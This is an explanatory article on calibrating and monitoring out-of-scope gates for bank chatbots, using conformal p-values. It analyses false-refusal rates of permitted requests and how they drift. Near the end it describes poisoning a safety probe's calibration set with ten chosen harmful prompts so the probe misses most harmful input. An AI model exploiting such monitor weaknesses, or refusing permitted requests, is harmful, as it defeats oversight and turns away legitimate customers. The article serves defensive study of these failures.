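Neither the 2020 systems nor the 2025 cascade came near the scores above 90% that similar classifiers had reached on permitted queries in curated datasets such as CLINC150. Even the 2020 figures are generous, because they come from a threshold so low that the systems declined very little. The 2025 cascade had a harder task, since it also had to reject out-of-scope messages. Its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dated, so newer models may do better.

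Wording explains part of the gap. HINT3 removed training examples that a model rated as having the same meaning as others, and BERT's accuracy on the mattress shop's messages fell from 73.5% to 57.1%. Accuracy should have barely changed if the classifiers had learned meanings, though some of the loss may come from having fewer training examples, 180 instead of 328.

Out-of-scope messages made up 42% to 72% of these test sets, far above the 2% in the earlier base-rate example. But the out-of-scope label covers any question about the business that the bot had no answer for, and every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages. A question about the price of a mattress counted as out of scope if it mixed two languages, so a system scored higher for refusing to answer it. If a bank copied this labelling rule, it would count such refusals as correct, and its statistics would not show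 that it refused some customers more often than others.

### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

As described earlier, a bank can set its threshold so that 95% of held-out permitted requests pass. Conformal p-values turn this method into a guarantee. With n held-out requests, called the calibration set, the p-value of a new request is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as anomalous as the new one) / (n + 1)

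With n = 99 calibration requests, p = 1/100 = 0.01 if none of them looks as odd as the new request. If four do, p = 5/100 = 0.05, and if 30 do, p = 31/100 = 0.31. A bank that accepts a 5% false refusal rate declines every request with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which means any request that looks odder than the fifth-oddest calibration request.

If the new request is permitted and resembles the calibration set, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all 100 requests are ranked by oddness, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5%. This requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new requests would not change the probabilities. For this guarantee, the bank doesn't need to assume anything about how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

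For the same reason, the guarantee covers only false refusals. A gate that gave every message a random score would satisfy it, declining 5% of both permitted and off-topic requests. The linear gate in the Banking77 table did no better than this random gate, catching 4% of off-topic requests.

The number of calibration requests also limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 requests, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so a bank that wants to decline only 0.2% of permitted requests needs at least 499.

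Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, also point out that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a bank might have drawn, while a real bank has only one. With 99 calibration requests, the long-run false refusal rate would lie between about 2% and 9% for nine banks in ten. With 999, the range would be about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but catch fewer outliers. In *SCOPE*, gates set for a 5% false refusal rate declined between 1.1% and 8.6% of permitted requests, depending on the dataset, and small samples could account for much of that spread.

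The guarantee also applies only to the average across customers. A gate could decline 4% of permitted requests from most customers and 24% from a group that sends one in twenty of those requests, and still decline 5% overall.

### How the calibration set goes out of date

Suppose the bank launches a savings feature called Pots, and customers start asking "How many Pots can I have?" The policy permits the question, but no calibration request mentions Pots, and an encoder might place the message nearer to cookware than to banking. If such questions made up 10% of permitted traffic and the gate declined 40% of them, the overall false refusal rate would rise from 5% to 8.5%. The guarantee would still be mathematically valid, but it never applied to these messages.

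A news event can do the same, and it can also bring off-topic requests that share words with permitted ones. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, customers asked the mattress shop "Covid19 how can you deliver". The bot had no answer to this, so the correct response was to treat it as out of scope. All four commercial platforms tested in HINT3 matched it to the permitted question of whether the shop delivers to a given postcode.

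A new group of users can break the assumption without asking for anything new. If the bank opens accounts for teenagers, they will ask about lost cards and forgotten PINs like other customers, but they may word their questions in ways that no calibration request does.

A threshold can also stop holding when the language model is updated, even if the customers haven't changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied safety probes that read a language model's activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, because the update shifted most scores together and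 left their order intact. A bank that checked only AUROC after an update like the worst one would not notice that its gate was wrongly turning away 15 times as many customers.

### Noticing the change

A gate's refusal rate is easy to track but hard to interpret. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system, notes that allow and block rates are not error rates, which can only be measured with labelled examples. If the refusal rate of a bank's assistant rises from 7% to 12%, the gate could be correctly declining more recipe requests or mistakenly declining more questions about Pots.

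Statistical alarms have the same limitation. *SCOPE* includes a test that starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each message. With a 5% false refusal budget and the paper's default settings, a refusal multiplies the score by about 6 and an acceptance by about 0.74, and the alarm sounds at 100. If the true refusal rate never exceeds the budget, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the bank runs the test. But the score tends to grow only when refusals exceed about 15%, so the test could easily miss a doubling from 5% to 10%. With the three distance gates, the alarm sounded on every stream of harmless paraphrases.

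People therefore have to read some messages, and they will find errors with less reading if they start with refusals. In the earlier example with 2% off-topic traffic, a random sample of 200 refusals would contain about 144 permitted requests, while 200 acceptances would usually contain no off-topic ones. Reviewers can find more missed off-topic requests by also reading acceptances close to the threshold, though a disguised request may score far below it.

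Wrong refusals can also be harder to detect than wrong acceptances. An accepted request produces an answer and perhaps a complaint, but a customer who is refused may just leave. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes this problem for companies that use automated tests to decide which software changes to release. These companies don't observe what would have happened if they had made the opposite decision, so the paper proposes sending a random fraction of decisions to a full experiment. A bank could similarly pass a random 1% of refusals to staff, who would help the customer if the request turned out to be permitted.

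### Recalibrating, retraining and the danger of unreviewed traffic

Recalibration means scoring a fresh set of permitted requests and setting the threshold again. After a model update, the bank can reuse its old requests, since only their scores have changed. When Shire and Kim did this, the average share of harmless prompts flagged returned to within 4% of its target. They also used the mean and spread of the stored prompts' new scores to check whether recalibration was needed. This check caught 92% of the cases where the flag rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and it cleared 90% of the other cases.

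Requests collected before a product launch are no use for calibrating a threshold for questions about the product, because none of them mentions it. *ConfHit* (2026) notes that conformal p-values have been extended to covariate shift. The extensions give more weight to calibration requests of the kinds that have become more common. This helps when the proportions of requests change, but not when the calibration set lacks a kind of request.

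Recalibration only moves the threshold, so it can't help when unusual permitted messages score higher than index-fund questions. The bank then has to change the detector, by adding reviewed examples to a distance gate's reference set or by retraining a classifier. Chua and colleagues recommend sampling and labelling live queries for this purpose, partly to correct biases in synthetic training data. If the gate takes the scope description as input, adding a sentence about Pots to the description may be enough when they launch. An added sentence won't help the toddler's parent, because the policy already permits that request. After any of these changes the bank has to recalibrate, because the scores will change.

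To save the cost of labelling, a bank may add live traffic to its permitted set without review. If it adds everything, forbidden subjects that customers often raise, such as index funds, will soon look permitted.

Adding only the messages that the gate accepted creates the opposite problem. Suppose the bank replaces its calibration set every month with accepted messages and resets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. The new set is missing the requests that the gate wrongly declined, so each reset cuts off another 5% of the legitimate requests that still passed. Even if customers never changed, the false refusal rate would climb from 5% to almost 10% after one reset and to about 26% after five.

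A few bad examples can ruin a strict threshold. Shire and Kim put ten harmful prompts, chosen for their high scores, into a reference set of 1,000. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and the harmful prompts had all ten. After the threshold was reset, the probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ordinary contamination would usually do less damage than a deliberate attack. If 20 of a bank's 1,000 unreviewed messages were off-topic and outscored all the permitted ones, a 1% threshold would catch only ten of them, while a 5% threshold would catch all 20. A bank that wants very few false refusals therefore has the most reason to have someone read the highest-scoring messages before they enter the calibration set.
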